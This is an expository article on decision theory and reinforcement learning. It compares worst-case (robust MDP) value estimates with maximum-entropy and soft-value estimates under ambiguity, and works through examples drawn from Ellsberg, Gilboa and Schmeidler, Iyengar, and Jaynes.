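# Worst-case and maximum-entropy value estimates in sequential learning under ambiguity

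## The decision problem and the two value estimates

In sequential learning, a learner chooses an action, observes what follows, and uses that observation to choose again. For example, a doctor adjusts a treatment from visit to visit, and a shop reorders stock each week. To choose well, the learner needs to know each action's value, which includes both its immediate payoff and the later payoffs it makes possible. Computing this value requires a model of what each action yields and leads to, and a model built from limited experience will be partly wrong. Often the learner cannot assign probabilities to the ways the model may be wrong, a condition decision theorists call ambiguity.

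The worst-case estimate is the lowest value given by any model that the evidence leaves plausible. Researchers in robust optimisation developed it. The maximum-entropy estimate comes mainly from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. It uses a single model and adds a bonus for randomness in the learner's own choices, measured by entropy.

### States, actions and value

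The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner is in a state s and picks an action a. It then moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s,a) and collects a reward r(s,a,s′). "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

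Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the whole process stops after any given step. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

V(s) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ), starting in s and following π.

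Nobody needs to add up the infinite sum. The Bellman update re-estimates each state's value from the next reward and the current guess about the next state:

V(s) ← Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) ( r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ).

The computation starts from any guess, such as zero everywhere, and repeats the update. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the one correct V. This evaluates a given policy. To find the best policy, the update takes the maximum over actions instead of the average. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the standard result that, when the model is known, some best policy takes one fixed action in each state, so a learner with a correct model gains nothing by randomising.

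An example from the same notes shows how this changes when the model is uncertain. From a starting state, two actions lead either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, or to a bad state, which gives 0, and both states lead back to the start. The first action reaches the good state with probability p, the second with probability 1 − p. Suppose the learner knows only that p is either 0 or 1. Among policies that ignore the past, the best guarantee comes from tossing a fair coin at every visit to the start, which is worth 2.37 with γ = 0.9. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, observe which state the chosen action reaches, and from then on take the action that reaches the good state. This guarantees 4.29, compared with 4.74 for a learner who knew p from the start.

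### Risk and ambiguity

A bet on a fair coin carries risk, meaning that the outcome is unknown but its probability is known. Under ambiguity, the probability is unknown too. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices under ambiguity that reasonable people made deliberately, but from which nobody could infer meaningful probabilities.

One of Ellsberg's examples has two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the second holds 50 of each. Most people preferred to draw from the second urn when offered $100 for drawing red, and also when offered $100 for drawing black. No single belief about the first urn explains both choices, because the first choice implies that the probability of drawing red from it is below one half, and the second implies that it is above one half.

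A second example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The typical respondent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Ranking each bet by its lowest chance of winning across all possible contents of the urn reproduces this pattern. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

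Ellsberg posed his urn problems as thought experiments, largely to seminar audiences of economists and decision theorists, so the answers are weak evidence of how common it is to prefer the urn with known contents. A minority preferred the urn with unknown contents, and he thought them no less reasonable. Ambiguity is a property of the learner's information, and disliking it needs a separate argument. Ellsberg's own decision rule relied only partly on the worst case. It took a weighted average of the expected payoff under the best estimate of the probabilities and the lowest expected payoff, with more weight on the best estimate the more confident the person was in it.

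An MDP can involve both risk and ambiguity. Risk is present even when the transition probabilities are known exactly, because two runs of the same policy can earn different amounts. Ambiguity arises when the learner does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) makes a closely related distinction between internal and parametric variance. Internal variance is the spread in earnings when the model is perfectly known. Parametric variance is the spread in the computed value when one estimates the model many times, each time from new data.

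Their data came from a mail-order firm deciding which customers should receive a catalogue, with about 1.72 million customers and more than 160 million transactions. Internal variance averages out over so many customers, so only parametric variance matters to the firm, and it remained noticeable. Using the whole database, they estimated the value of the firm's existing policy at $5.88, averaged over states. When they split the database into segments of about 1.5 million transactions and estimated the model separately in each, the values had a standard deviation of 5.1% of that figure. With segments of 16 million transactions, the standard deviation was still 2.9%.

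### Bias, variance and the source of the error

Let V be the true value of a policy and V̂ the learner's estimate of it, which depends on the data it happened to see. Three quantities describe how good the estimate is:

- Bias is E(V̂) − V, the average error over repeated datasets.
- Variance is E( (V̂ − E(V̂))² ), the spread of the estimates around their own average.
- Mean squared error is E( (V̂ − V)² ), which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

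An estimate can therefore be wrong on average and still have the smaller mean squared error if it varies less from one dataset to the next.

Errors about rewards and errors about transitions affect these quantities differently. Suppose a machine earns 1 each day and survives to the next day with probability 0.9. With γ = 0.9, its value is 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26. If the learner knows the survival probability but must estimate the daily earnings, and its estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 depending on the dataset, the computed values are 2.63 and 7.89. Their average is 5.26, so there is no bias. Now suppose the learner knows the earnings, but its estimate of the survival probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0. That estimate is also right on average, but the computed values are 3.57 and 10, and their average of 6.79 is 29% too high.

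A policy's return is linear in the rewards, because it is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy reaches each state and action. It is not linear in the transition probabilities, because the chance of being in a given state after three steps involves products of three of them. For general chains, Mannor and colleagues express the average estimate as the true value plus a term for errors in the transitions and a term for any correlation between transition errors and reward errors. The bias is zero when the transitions are exact and the reward estimates are right on average.

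For a fixed policy and a reasonable amount of data, they found that the standard deviation was typically much larger than the bias, so they concluded that correcting the bias was not worthwhile. That conclusion does not apply to a learner that compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) reviews the literature on worst-case methods and cites this "optimizer's curse" as one motive for them. It adds that in repeated choice the skewed belief persists through the whole planning period.

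The same algebra affects how hard the worst case is to handle. Grand-Clément shows that when only the rewards are uncertain, and the set of possible rewards is closed and bounded, some policy that depends only on the current state achieves the best guarantee. This result assumes that the learner sees states and actions but cannot learn from the rewards it has collected. When the transitions are uncertain, there may be no such policy, as the example with the good and bad states shows.

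### The two estimates

Both estimates start from a nominal model, the learner's single best guess at the transitions and rewards. The worst-case estimate also needs an ambiguity set U, the collection of models that the learner treats as possible. Many papers call it the uncertainty set; *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the two names as synonyms. A simple version contains every set of transition probabilities within some margin of the observed frequencies, with a narrower margin where there are more observations. The worst-case value of a policy is then

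V_worst(s) = min over (P, r) in U of E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ).

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines the worst-case value with rewards and transitions varying together. Choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value amounts to a game in which the learner picks a policy and an imagined opponent then picks the model that gives that policy its lowest value.

The soft value uses the nominal model alone. It adds to each step's reward the entropy of the policy in the current state, H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), multiplied by a weight τ called the temperature:

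V_soft(s) = E( Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + τH(π) in state sₜ) ), under the nominal model.

Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action. With two actions, it is highest when both are equally likely, at log 2, or about 0.69. Setting τ to zero gives the ordinary value. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) omits the discount from the same objective, since a constant chance of stopping at each step has the same effect. Each estimate has its own version of the Bellman update.

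Both estimates deliberately differ from the expected return. If the true model lies in U, the worst-case value cannot exceed the policy's true value. The soft value is at least the policy's ordinary value under the nominal model, because the entropy bonus is never negative when the list of actions is finite. The soft formula contains no ambiguity set and so no term for how much the learner knows. Linking an entropy bonus to ambiguity therefore requires a further argument.

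### Two meanings of "maximum entropy"

The phrase "maximum entropy" refers to two different procedures. The older one is a rule for forming beliefs. The learner adopts the most spread-out probability distribution that fits the known facts. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces gives each face a probability of 1/6, and someone who knows only that a quantity lies between two limits spreads belief evenly between them. The learner then takes the action with the highest expected payoff under that distribution.

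In reinforcement learning, "maximum-entropy value" usually refers to the soft value, where the entropy is that of the learner's choice of action. Eysenbach and Levine trace soft-value methods back to the maximum entropy principle, which helps to explain why soft values are so easily confused with estimates based on that principle. The two produce different behaviour. In an earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), Eysenbach and Levine stress that the entropy-regularised objective does not maximise expected utility. Its solution gives every action a nonzero probability that grows exponentially with reward.

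The procedures can lead to different choices between two slot-machine arms. Suppose the learner knows that arm A pays 0.5. Its best estimate for arm B is 0.7, but it considers anything from 0.4 to 1.0 plausible. The worst-case rule chooses A because B might pay only 0.4. The maximum-entropy (most spread-out) belief over B's range is uniform, with an average of 0.7, so a learner with that belief chooses B. An entropy-regularised policy randomises between the arms, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(estimated pay/τ).

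| Rule | Chance of choosing B | Expected pay at the best estimates | Value assigned to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Most spread-out belief | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 1 | 55% | 0.61 | 1.30 |

At τ = 1 the assigned value is higher than anything either arm could yield, because more than half of it is the entropy bonus. If the learner gathers data on B until its plausible range shrinks to between 0.69 and 0.71, the worst-case rule switches to B. The entropy-regularised policy does not change, because the best estimates are the same, and at τ = 1 it still picks the inferior arm 45% of the time. However, a learner that follows the worst-case rule from the start may never try B and so never collect those data.

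Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the choice unchanged under the worst-case rule and the spread-out belief. For the entropy-regularised policy, it has the same effect on behaviour as dividing the temperature τ by ten, so τ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.

The best worst-case policy can be random even without an entropy bonus. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the learner does not know which is which. Always taking the same action guarantees only 0, while choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees an average of 0.5 per step. The coin toss is therefore the best worst-case policy, and an entropy-regularised learner that estimates both actions at 0.5 would choose it too.

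## The case for worst-case value estimates

The argument for judging a choice by its lowest plausible value is older than reinforcement learning. Abraham Wald proposed choosing the statistical procedure whose largest expected loss, over all the conditions that might hold, is smallest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote Wald's 1950 argument that such a solution is reasonable when a prior distribution over those conditions "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the lowest utility, which is why the rule is called maximin. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule differs in that it compares each result with the best the chooser could have had under the same conditions.

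Wald offered the rule as sensible advice. Gilboa and Schmeidler, two economists, derived it from conditions on a person's preferences, starting from Ellsberg's urns.

### Why one prior is not enough

No single belief about the unknown urn's mix fits most people's choices between Ellsberg's two urns. Most people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix, and Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, adds that most do not care which colour they bet on. A single prior would then have to put the chance of red at one half, which would make the two urns equally good. Risk aversion cannot explain the preference for the known urn, because every bet has the same two prizes and only their probabilities could differ.

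Now suppose the person holds a set of priors, such as every chance of red from 0.4 to 0.6, and values each bet at its lowest expected utility, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. Bets on red and black from the unknown urn are then worth 0.4 each, while bets on the known urn are worth 0.5. The person is indifferent between colours but still prefers the known urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler asked which preferences have this form in general. Their objects of choice, called acts, assign a lottery with known odds to each possible state of the world. Four of their axioms are ordinary. Preferences are complete and transitive; they are continuous; an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall; and the person is not indifferent between everything. The other two concern mixtures, in which a device with known odds decides which of two acts the person gets:

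- Certainty-independence: if a person prefers f to g, mixing both in the same proportion with a lottery that does not depend on the state leaves the preference unchanged, and the reverse holds too.
- Uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between f and g, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

The reason for uncertainty aversion is hedging. A fair coin toss between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture removes the ambiguity. Certainty-independence weakens the usual independence axiom, which allows mixing with any act and so rules out a preference for hedging. Under the usual axiom, someone indifferent between red and black must stay indifferent when each bet is mixed half and half with black. The first mixture is the coin toss, with its known chance of one half, and the second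 is just the bet on black. The known and unknown urns would then be equally good, contrary to what most people choose.

Their theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of priors such that the person ranks acts by

min over P in C of E_P( u(f) ),

and that the set C is then unique. The proof first gives each act the utility of the sure lottery that the person finds equally good. Certainty-independence makes this number shift and scale in step with the act's utilities. Uncertainty aversion makes the value of a sum of two utility profiles at least the sum of their values. A function with these properties is the minimum of a family of linear ones, and each linear one turns out to be an expectation under some probability distribution.

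The theorem supports the minimum only for someone who accepts uncertainty aversion, and Ellsberg's minority, who preferred the unknown urn, do not. It also does not determine how large the set of priors C should be. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives the minimum a more modest role. It defines choosing f over g as objectively rational if f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set. The minimum is a second, subjective standard, which also ranks pairs of acts on which the priors disagree. The two standards never conflict, because an act that does at least as well under every prior cannot have a lower minimum.

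### The robust Markov decision process

In an MDP the learner meets its uncertainty again at every step, so the minimum has to pass through a long chain of decisions. Two groups worked out how to do this in the early 2000s: Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, who built on Gilboa and Schmeidler's idea of many priors, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Each state s and action a receives its own set P(s,a) of possible distributions over the next state. The robust Bellman update is

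V(s) ← maxₐ min over p in P(s,a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) ( r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ).

The only change from the ordinary update is the inner minimum. Repeated updates still converge from any starting guess.

The result is the worst-case value defined in the previous section only if the opponent's choice of p in one state does not restrict its choices elsewhere. This assumption is called rectangularity. Under it, the set of complete models is a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals, so one minimisation over complete models splits into many small ones. Grand-Clément explains why this matters from the opponent's side. Once the learner's policy is fixed, the opponent faces its own MDP, with the same states, transition distributions as its actions, and the negatives of the learner's rewards as its own. Ordinary MDPs are easy to solve because the decision-maker can choose freely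 in each state, and rectangularity gives the opponent the same freedom.

One of his examples, slightly simplified, shows what goes wrong without it. The learner starts in state A or state B with equal probability and makes a single decision. In A, the better action has an average reward of 1 − p. In B, a safe action has a reward of 0 and a gamble has an average reward of 2p − 1. The same unknown p, anywhere from 0 to 1, applies in both states. A learner who knew it would start in B would take the safe action, because the gamble's average reward could be as low as −1. A learner who may start in either state does better in the worst case by gambling half the time in B. Its expected reward is then ½(1 − p) + ¼(2p − 1), which equals ¼ whatever p is, because losses in one state offset gains in the other. The best action in B therefore depends on how likely the learner was to start in A, and no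 update that handles one state at a time can account for this.

The computation can also become intractable. Grand-Clément proves that, for general ambiguity sets, evaluating the worst case of even one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. In the construction, the learner has no choices to make. It earns 1 whenever it returns to its starting point on a map, and the opponent picks the routes to delay the return. A constraint linking the states prevents the average return time from exceeding the number of points. Finding the worst case then reveals whether a round trip exists that visits every point exactly once, and deciding this is known to be NP-hard.

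### The guarantee

If the true model lies in the ambiguity set, a policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its true expected return. The bound holds for all policies at once, so it still holds for the policy the learner selects for having the highest estimate. An ordinary estimate of the selected policy's value tends to be too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

When the set of models comes from data, the chosen policy is at least as likely to achieve its promised return as the set is to contain the true model. Grand-Clément sets this result as an exercise. The policy's chance of achieving that return may well be higher, because a true model outside the set can be better than expected. Iyengar points out that replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an upper bound with the same amount of computation, so the learner can obtain a range for the best achievable return.

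The guarantee covers average returns, not any single run. It also relies on rectangularity, which lets the opponent pick a new distribution each time the learner returns to the same state, although in many applications the true probabilities are fixed but unknown. Iyengar proved that for policies that depend only on the current state, an opponent who can change the distribution cannot push the value any lower than one who must keep it fixed. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that for problems with a fixed end date and discounted costs, the gap between these two cases shrinks geometrically as the end date moves further away.

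They also concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", but Iyengar's timings on random problems were less favourable. With 500 states, repeated updates solved the ordinary problem in about 4.7 seconds and the robust one in 8 to 9 seconds. With 2,000 states, the times were 136 and 650 seconds, although the number of rounds barely differed. He warned that his code was not optimised. For sets defined by a norm (a kind of distance) around the nominal model, *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) rewrites the minimum as a regularisation term, so that robust updates take about as much computation as ordinary ones.

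### One update in numbers

Suppose an action pays nothing now and leads to a next state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and worth 0 otherwise. Ignoring the discount, its nominal value is 0.9. To find a worst case, the learner needs a measure of how far another distribution p is from the nominal distribution q. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) log( p(s′)/q(s′) ),

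which is zero when the two are equal. A KL ball of radius η contains every p with D(p‖q) ≤ η. With η = 0.05, the lowest probability of the good state inside the ball is 0.793, so the worst-case value is about 0.79. The highest is about 0.98. If the learner also had a safe action worth 0.82, the nominal values would favour the gamble and the worst-case values the safe action.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed replacing the hard limit with a price. The opponent may choose any p but pays λ for each unit of divergence, so the value is

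min over p of Σ p(s′)V(s′) + λD(p‖q).

Economists call preferences of this form multiplier preferences, and write θ for λ. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online lecture in economics, derives the solution in a few lines. Because the probabilities must sum to one, at the minimum the derivative with respect to each p(s′) equals the same constant μ:

V(s′) + λ log( p(s′)/q(s′) ) + λ = μ.

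Solving for p gives

p(s′) = q(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ q(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ).

The opponent shifts probability towards bad states, exponentially in how bad they are. It follows that log(p(s′)/q(s′)) equals −V(s′)/λ − log Z, and putting this back into the objective cancels every term in V. What remains is

−λ log E_q( exp(−V/λ) ).

With λ = 1, the value in the example is −log(0.9e⁻¹ + 0.1), or about 0.84. The opponent lowers the probability of the good state to 0.768, a change with a divergence of 0.073, and 0.768 + 0.073 is also about 0.84.

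The penalty weight λ and the radius η are two ways of describing the same opponent. Iyengar shows that the worst case over a ball of radius η is the maximum, over all λ, of the penalised formula minus λη. At the maximising λ, the opponent's best choice lies exactly at radius η. For η = 0.05, this λ is about 1.17. The penalised value is then 0.852, and subtracting λη, or 0.059, gives the ball's worst-case value of 0.793. A smaller radius corresponds to a larger λ.

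The correspondence holds for one action at a time, because the matching λ depends on the values of the next states. If every value is ten times larger, the ball's estimate also grows tenfold. The penalised estimate at the same λ becomes much more pessimistic, because the opponent gains ten times as much from each shift in probability while the penalty for that shift stays the same.

| Estimate | Good state worth 1 | Good state worth 10 |
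|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.90 | 9.00 |
| KL ball, η = 0.05 | 0.79 | 7.93 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.84 | 2.30 |
| KL penalty, λ = 10 | 0.90 | 8.41 |

Preferences based on a KL ball satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, but multiplier preferences violate one of them, certainty-independence, because mixing acts with a sure outcome shrinks the stakes and so can change how the acts are ranked. Strzalecki places multiplier preferences in a wider family, variational preferences, in which any penalty function c(p) can replace λD(p‖q). If the penalty is zero inside a convex set and infinite outside it, the result is the plain minimum over that set. He notes that applied work uses the penalised form mainly because it is easier to handle. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates games between a decision-maker and an opponent under the KL-ball and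 penalised forms to each other and to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

A more serious difficulty is that engineers use the same penalised formula for a purely risk-averse controller with complete confidence in its model. QuantEcon derives both versions and notes that the risk-sensitive one uses a single distribution, so it seems to express no distrust of the model. When V is normally distributed with variance σ², both equal the mean minus σ²/(2λ), which is a penalty for ordinary risk. The two readings can be distinguished only if the person also faces lotteries with known odds and values those at their plain average. In Ellsberg's case, with a best guess of one half and λ = 1, a bet on the unknown urn is worth 0.38 and a bet on the known urn 0.5. A learner in an MDP usually has no such separation between known and unknown odds. With λ held fixed, the formula penalises the randomness of the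 next state however many times the learner has observed the transition.

### Is the ambiguity set arbitrary?

A critic can say that the worst case reflects only the designer's choice of set, since the set determines the answer. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory this is not a flaw, because the set describes the person's attitude and one could infer it from their choices. A guarantee about true returns also requires evidence for the set, which Iyengar provides by constructing it with statistical methods, as do Nilim and El Ghaoui.

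Suppose the learner has seen an action's outcome n times and uses the observed frequencies as its nominal distribution. For large n, 2n times the KL divergence between the true and observed distributions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are possible next states. Iyengar uses this to turn a confidence level into a radius. With two possible next states and 95% confidence, the radius is 3.84/(2n), so the ball of radius 0.05 above corresponds to about 38 observations.

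The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn against giving each probability its own interval, because such sets describe statistical error poorly and lead to very conservative policies. In a made-up example, ten next states each have an estimated probability of 0.1, based on 138 observations in total. Five are worth 1 and five are worth 0, so the nominal value is 0.5. Separate 95% intervals run from about 0.05 to 0.15, and the opponent can raise the probabilities of all five worthless states to 0.15 at once, which lowers the value to 0.25. The 95% KL ball for the same data gives a worst-case value of about 0.33, because it limits the total error across the ten probabilities.

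Even the order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. The KL ball above can only reweight outcomes with positive probability under the nominal model, since any probability on an outcome with q(s′) = 0 makes the divergence infinite. If the learner has never seen a failure, the opponent cannot introduce one. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood sets instead limit D(q‖p), where q holds the observed frequencies, and this allows some probability on unseen outcomes. Changing the order only moves the result from 0.79 to 0.78 in the worked example, but it matters much more for rare disasters that happen to be missing from the data.

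These methods require the designer to choose a confidence level, and a level chosen for each state–action pair does not hold for all pairs jointly. With ten pairs estimated independently, the 95% sets all contain the true transition probabilities only about 60% of the time. Raising each level to 99.5% restores joint coverage to at least 95%, but it roughly doubles the radius when there are two possible next states. A confidence region also accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the process that produced the data will not change. A designer concerned that conditions will shift therefore has to widen the set for reasons other than sampling error.

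### The pessimism of rectangular sets

Rectangularity allows every state to be at its worst at the same time. In the example with states A and B, a rectangular set lets the opponent use p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B, although p is a single number shared by both states. The guarantee drops from 0.25 to 0. Sampling error causes the same problem even when states share no parameter. Suppose a learner must pass through five states in a row, each with an estimated success probability of 0.9 based on 38 observations. The nominal chance of getting through is 0.59. With a separate 95% ball for each state, the worst-case chance is 0.793⁵, or 0.31. A single 95% region that limits the total divergence across all five states gives about 0.37, because five unlucky samples at once are much less likely than one. The single region is less pessimistic even though it is more likely to contain the truth, since five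 independent 95% balls all do so only 77% of the time.

A modest fix is to use sets that keep the states separate but link the actions within each state. Researchers call these sets s-rectangular, and call sets that separate every state and action sa-rectangular. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a learner wants to leave its current state. Its first action succeeds with probability p and its second with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. Success is worth 1 with the first action and 2 with the second, and the discount factor γ is one half. An sa-rectangular opponent can choose p separately for each action and block both, so the learner can guarantee only 0. An s-rectangular opponent must use the same p for both, so the learner can guarantee about 0.85 by taking the first action with probability √3 − 1, about 73%, at each attempt.

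Randomising helps here because the opponent commits to p before the learner draws an action. With sa-rectangular sets, some deterministic policy is always optimal. For convex s-rectangular sets, a policy that depends only on the current state still achieves the best guarantee, and repeated robust updates find it. Each update must solve for the action probabilities and the worst-case model together, whereas an sa-rectangular update handles each action separately.

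Sets that link different states are even less pessimistic. Some cap the number of states that may depart from the nominal model, on the assumption that many are unlikely to do so at once. Grand-Clément proves that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest assumption under which the convenient properties of the robust update hold, so dropping it means losing at least some of them. That can be worthwhile for a small problem with strongly linked uncertainties, such as treating a disease whose single unknown severity affects every stage of treatment. For large problems, rectangular sets remain the practical choice, and their estimates are best read as lower bounds that may be far below the true value.

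How much this caution reduces performance depends on the problem. Iyengar tested it on randomly generated problems in which the learner decides when to stop a changing process. At 95% confidence, the robust policies earned about 15% less than the ordinary ones if the nominal model was correct, but their worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high. He attributed this result to the two kinds of policy differing in only a few critical states. He called the experiments preliminary, and the worst-case comparison uses the measure that the robust policy maximises, so it does not measure how either policy would do under a typical true model.

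### The models that the minimum ignores

Suppose one policy earns 0.50 under every plausible model, and another earns 0.49 under one model and 0.90 under all the rest. The worst-case rule picks the first policy. Many people who dislike ambiguity would still find that choice hard to defend, and narrowing the set of plausible models does not change it as long as the model that gives 0.49 remains.

Ellsberg's rule, which averages the best estimate and the minimum, already reduces the problem. Variational preferences give each model a penalty based on how implausible it is, instead of classing it as possible or impossible. A far-fetched model gets a large penalty, so it determines the value only if the policy does very badly under it. However, a single model still determines the value, and the policy's performance under the others has no effect.

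Smooth preferences, which Strzalecki credits to Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, take every model into account. The person gives each model a weight, works out the expected return under each, and averages these returns after a transformation that makes low ones matter more. Suppose one model puts the chance of the good next state at 0.9 and another at 0.5, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The plain average is 0.82 and the minimum is 0.5. Applying the formula −θ log E(exp(−return/θ)) across the two models, with θ = 0.1, gives 0.65. Raising θ moves the value towards 0.82 and lowering it moves the value towards 0.5, so the minimum is a limiting case. The formula is the same as Hansen and Sargent's, but here it penalises disagreement between models and not the known randomness within each model. Soft-robust methods in reinforcement learning are similar in that they maximise an average over the ambiguity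 set or a blend of that average and its lower tail.

Defenders of worst-case estimates object to assigning weights to the possible models. Nilim and El Ghaoui reject the Bayesian approach because it requires complete knowledge of a prior over the transition probabilities, which is hard to obtain in practice. Someone who could supply such weights would no longer face ambiguity in the strict sense, and someone who guesses them has moved the ambiguity from the models to the weights. Averaging over complete models also makes computation harder, because the same model governs all the states and the robust Bellman update can no longer treat each state separately.

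## The case for maximum-entropy value estimates

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that a person should adopt the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with what the person knows. This rule was meant to replace the guessing that defenders of worst-case estimates say is unavoidable when anyone puts probabilities on the possible models. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, defended the rule on grounds of consistency, arguing that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He thought that probabilities that vary with personal opinion belong to psychology, not applied statistics.

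Jaynes's rule concerns beliefs. Reinforcement-learning researchers later applied entropy to the learner's choice of actions, and the arguments for doing so are different.

### From partial knowledge to one belief

Suppose a person knows only that the rolls of a loaded die average 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. Jaynes's rule selects the probabilities p(x) with the highest entropy among those that sum to one and have a mean of 4.5. The solution is

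p(x) = exp(λx)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and the known mean fixes λ, here at 0.371. The probabilities rise from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six. The entropy is 1.61, compared with 1.79 for a fair die.

Jaynes supported the rule with a counting argument. For M rolls of a die, the number of sequences that produce given frequencies grows roughly as exp(M × entropy of the frequencies). In 1,000 rolls, lowering the entropy by 0.01 cuts the number of sequences by a factor of about 22,000. Nearly all long sequences that average 4.5 therefore have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy ones.

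The maximum-entropy probabilities predict what the die will do only if the average reflects everything that constrains the die. A die loaded to show only fours and fives, equally often, also averages 4.5, and the probabilities would be badly wrong for it. Jaynes accepted this and treated a lasting mismatch between prediction and experiment as a sign that whoever made the prediction had left out a constraint.

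### A worst-case argument for maximum entropy

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, justify maximum entropy without relying on frequencies, using an argument they trace back at least to Flemming Topsøe's 1979 work. A forecaster announces a distribution q, then sees the outcome x and incurs a loss of −log q(x). This logarithmic loss is zero if the forecaster was certain of the outcome and infinite if they had ruled it out. The true distribution could be any member of a set Γ, such as all distributions over the faces of a die with a mean of 4.5. If Γ is closed and convex, then under very general conditions the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss is the maximum-entropy member of Γ.

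For the die, the maximum-entropy forecast has a loss of log Z − λx when the roll is x. This is linear in x, so the expected loss depends only on the mean and equals 1.61 under every distribution in Γ. Any other forecast has an expected loss above 1.61 if the maximum-entropy distribution is the true one, because the best forecast under logarithmic loss is always the true distribution. Its worst-case expected loss is therefore higher. For example, a forecast that puts half the probability on four and half on five has a loss of only 0.69 if it is correct, but an infinite loss if a six comes up.

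Choosing the most spread-out belief is itself a worst-case rule under logarithmic loss. This loss suits some real problems, such as designing codes that keep messages short or betting repeatedly to grow capital as fast as possible.

Most decisions have other losses. Grünwald and Dawid define a generalised entropy for each one, as the lowest expected loss that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve. Logarithmic loss gives the usual entropy, and squared error gives the variance. Under broad conditions, the distribution that maximises the generalised entropy still leads to the best worst-case choice, but it varies with the loss. They work through a quantity that can be −1, 0 or 1 and has a known mean. With a mean of 0.5, their formulas give three different beliefs:

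| Loss | Probability of −1 | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| Brier score (squared error of the forecast probabilities) | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
| Zero–one (1 for a wrong guess, 0 for a right one) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Having the right belief may not be enough either. Under the zero–one belief, guessing 0 and guessing 1 look equally good, since each is wrong half the time. But if the quantity is 1 with probability 0.75 and −1 with probability 0.25, guessing 0 is always wrong. Guessing 1 is wrong at most half the time under any distribution with the same mean.

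For a learner that only wants reward, the loss is the negative of the return. The distribution with the highest generalised entropy is then the one under which the best action earns least, so protecting against it amounts to following the worst-case rule. The theorem therefore gives no special support to ordinary entropy as a basis for estimating returns. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should maximise entropy, and they warn that doing so can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities as evidence arrives.

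### How to divide up the possibilities

The most persistent objection to Jaynes's rule is that its answer depends on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose a machine's probability of surviving each day is unknown but lies between 0.5 and 0.9. A uniform belief over that range gives an expected working life of 4.0 days. One could equally describe the machine by its average life, which lies between 2 and 10 days, and a uniform belief over that range gives 6.0 days. If the machine earns 1 a day, its undiscounted value is therefore 4.0 or 6.0 depending on the description, while its worst-case value is 2 under both.

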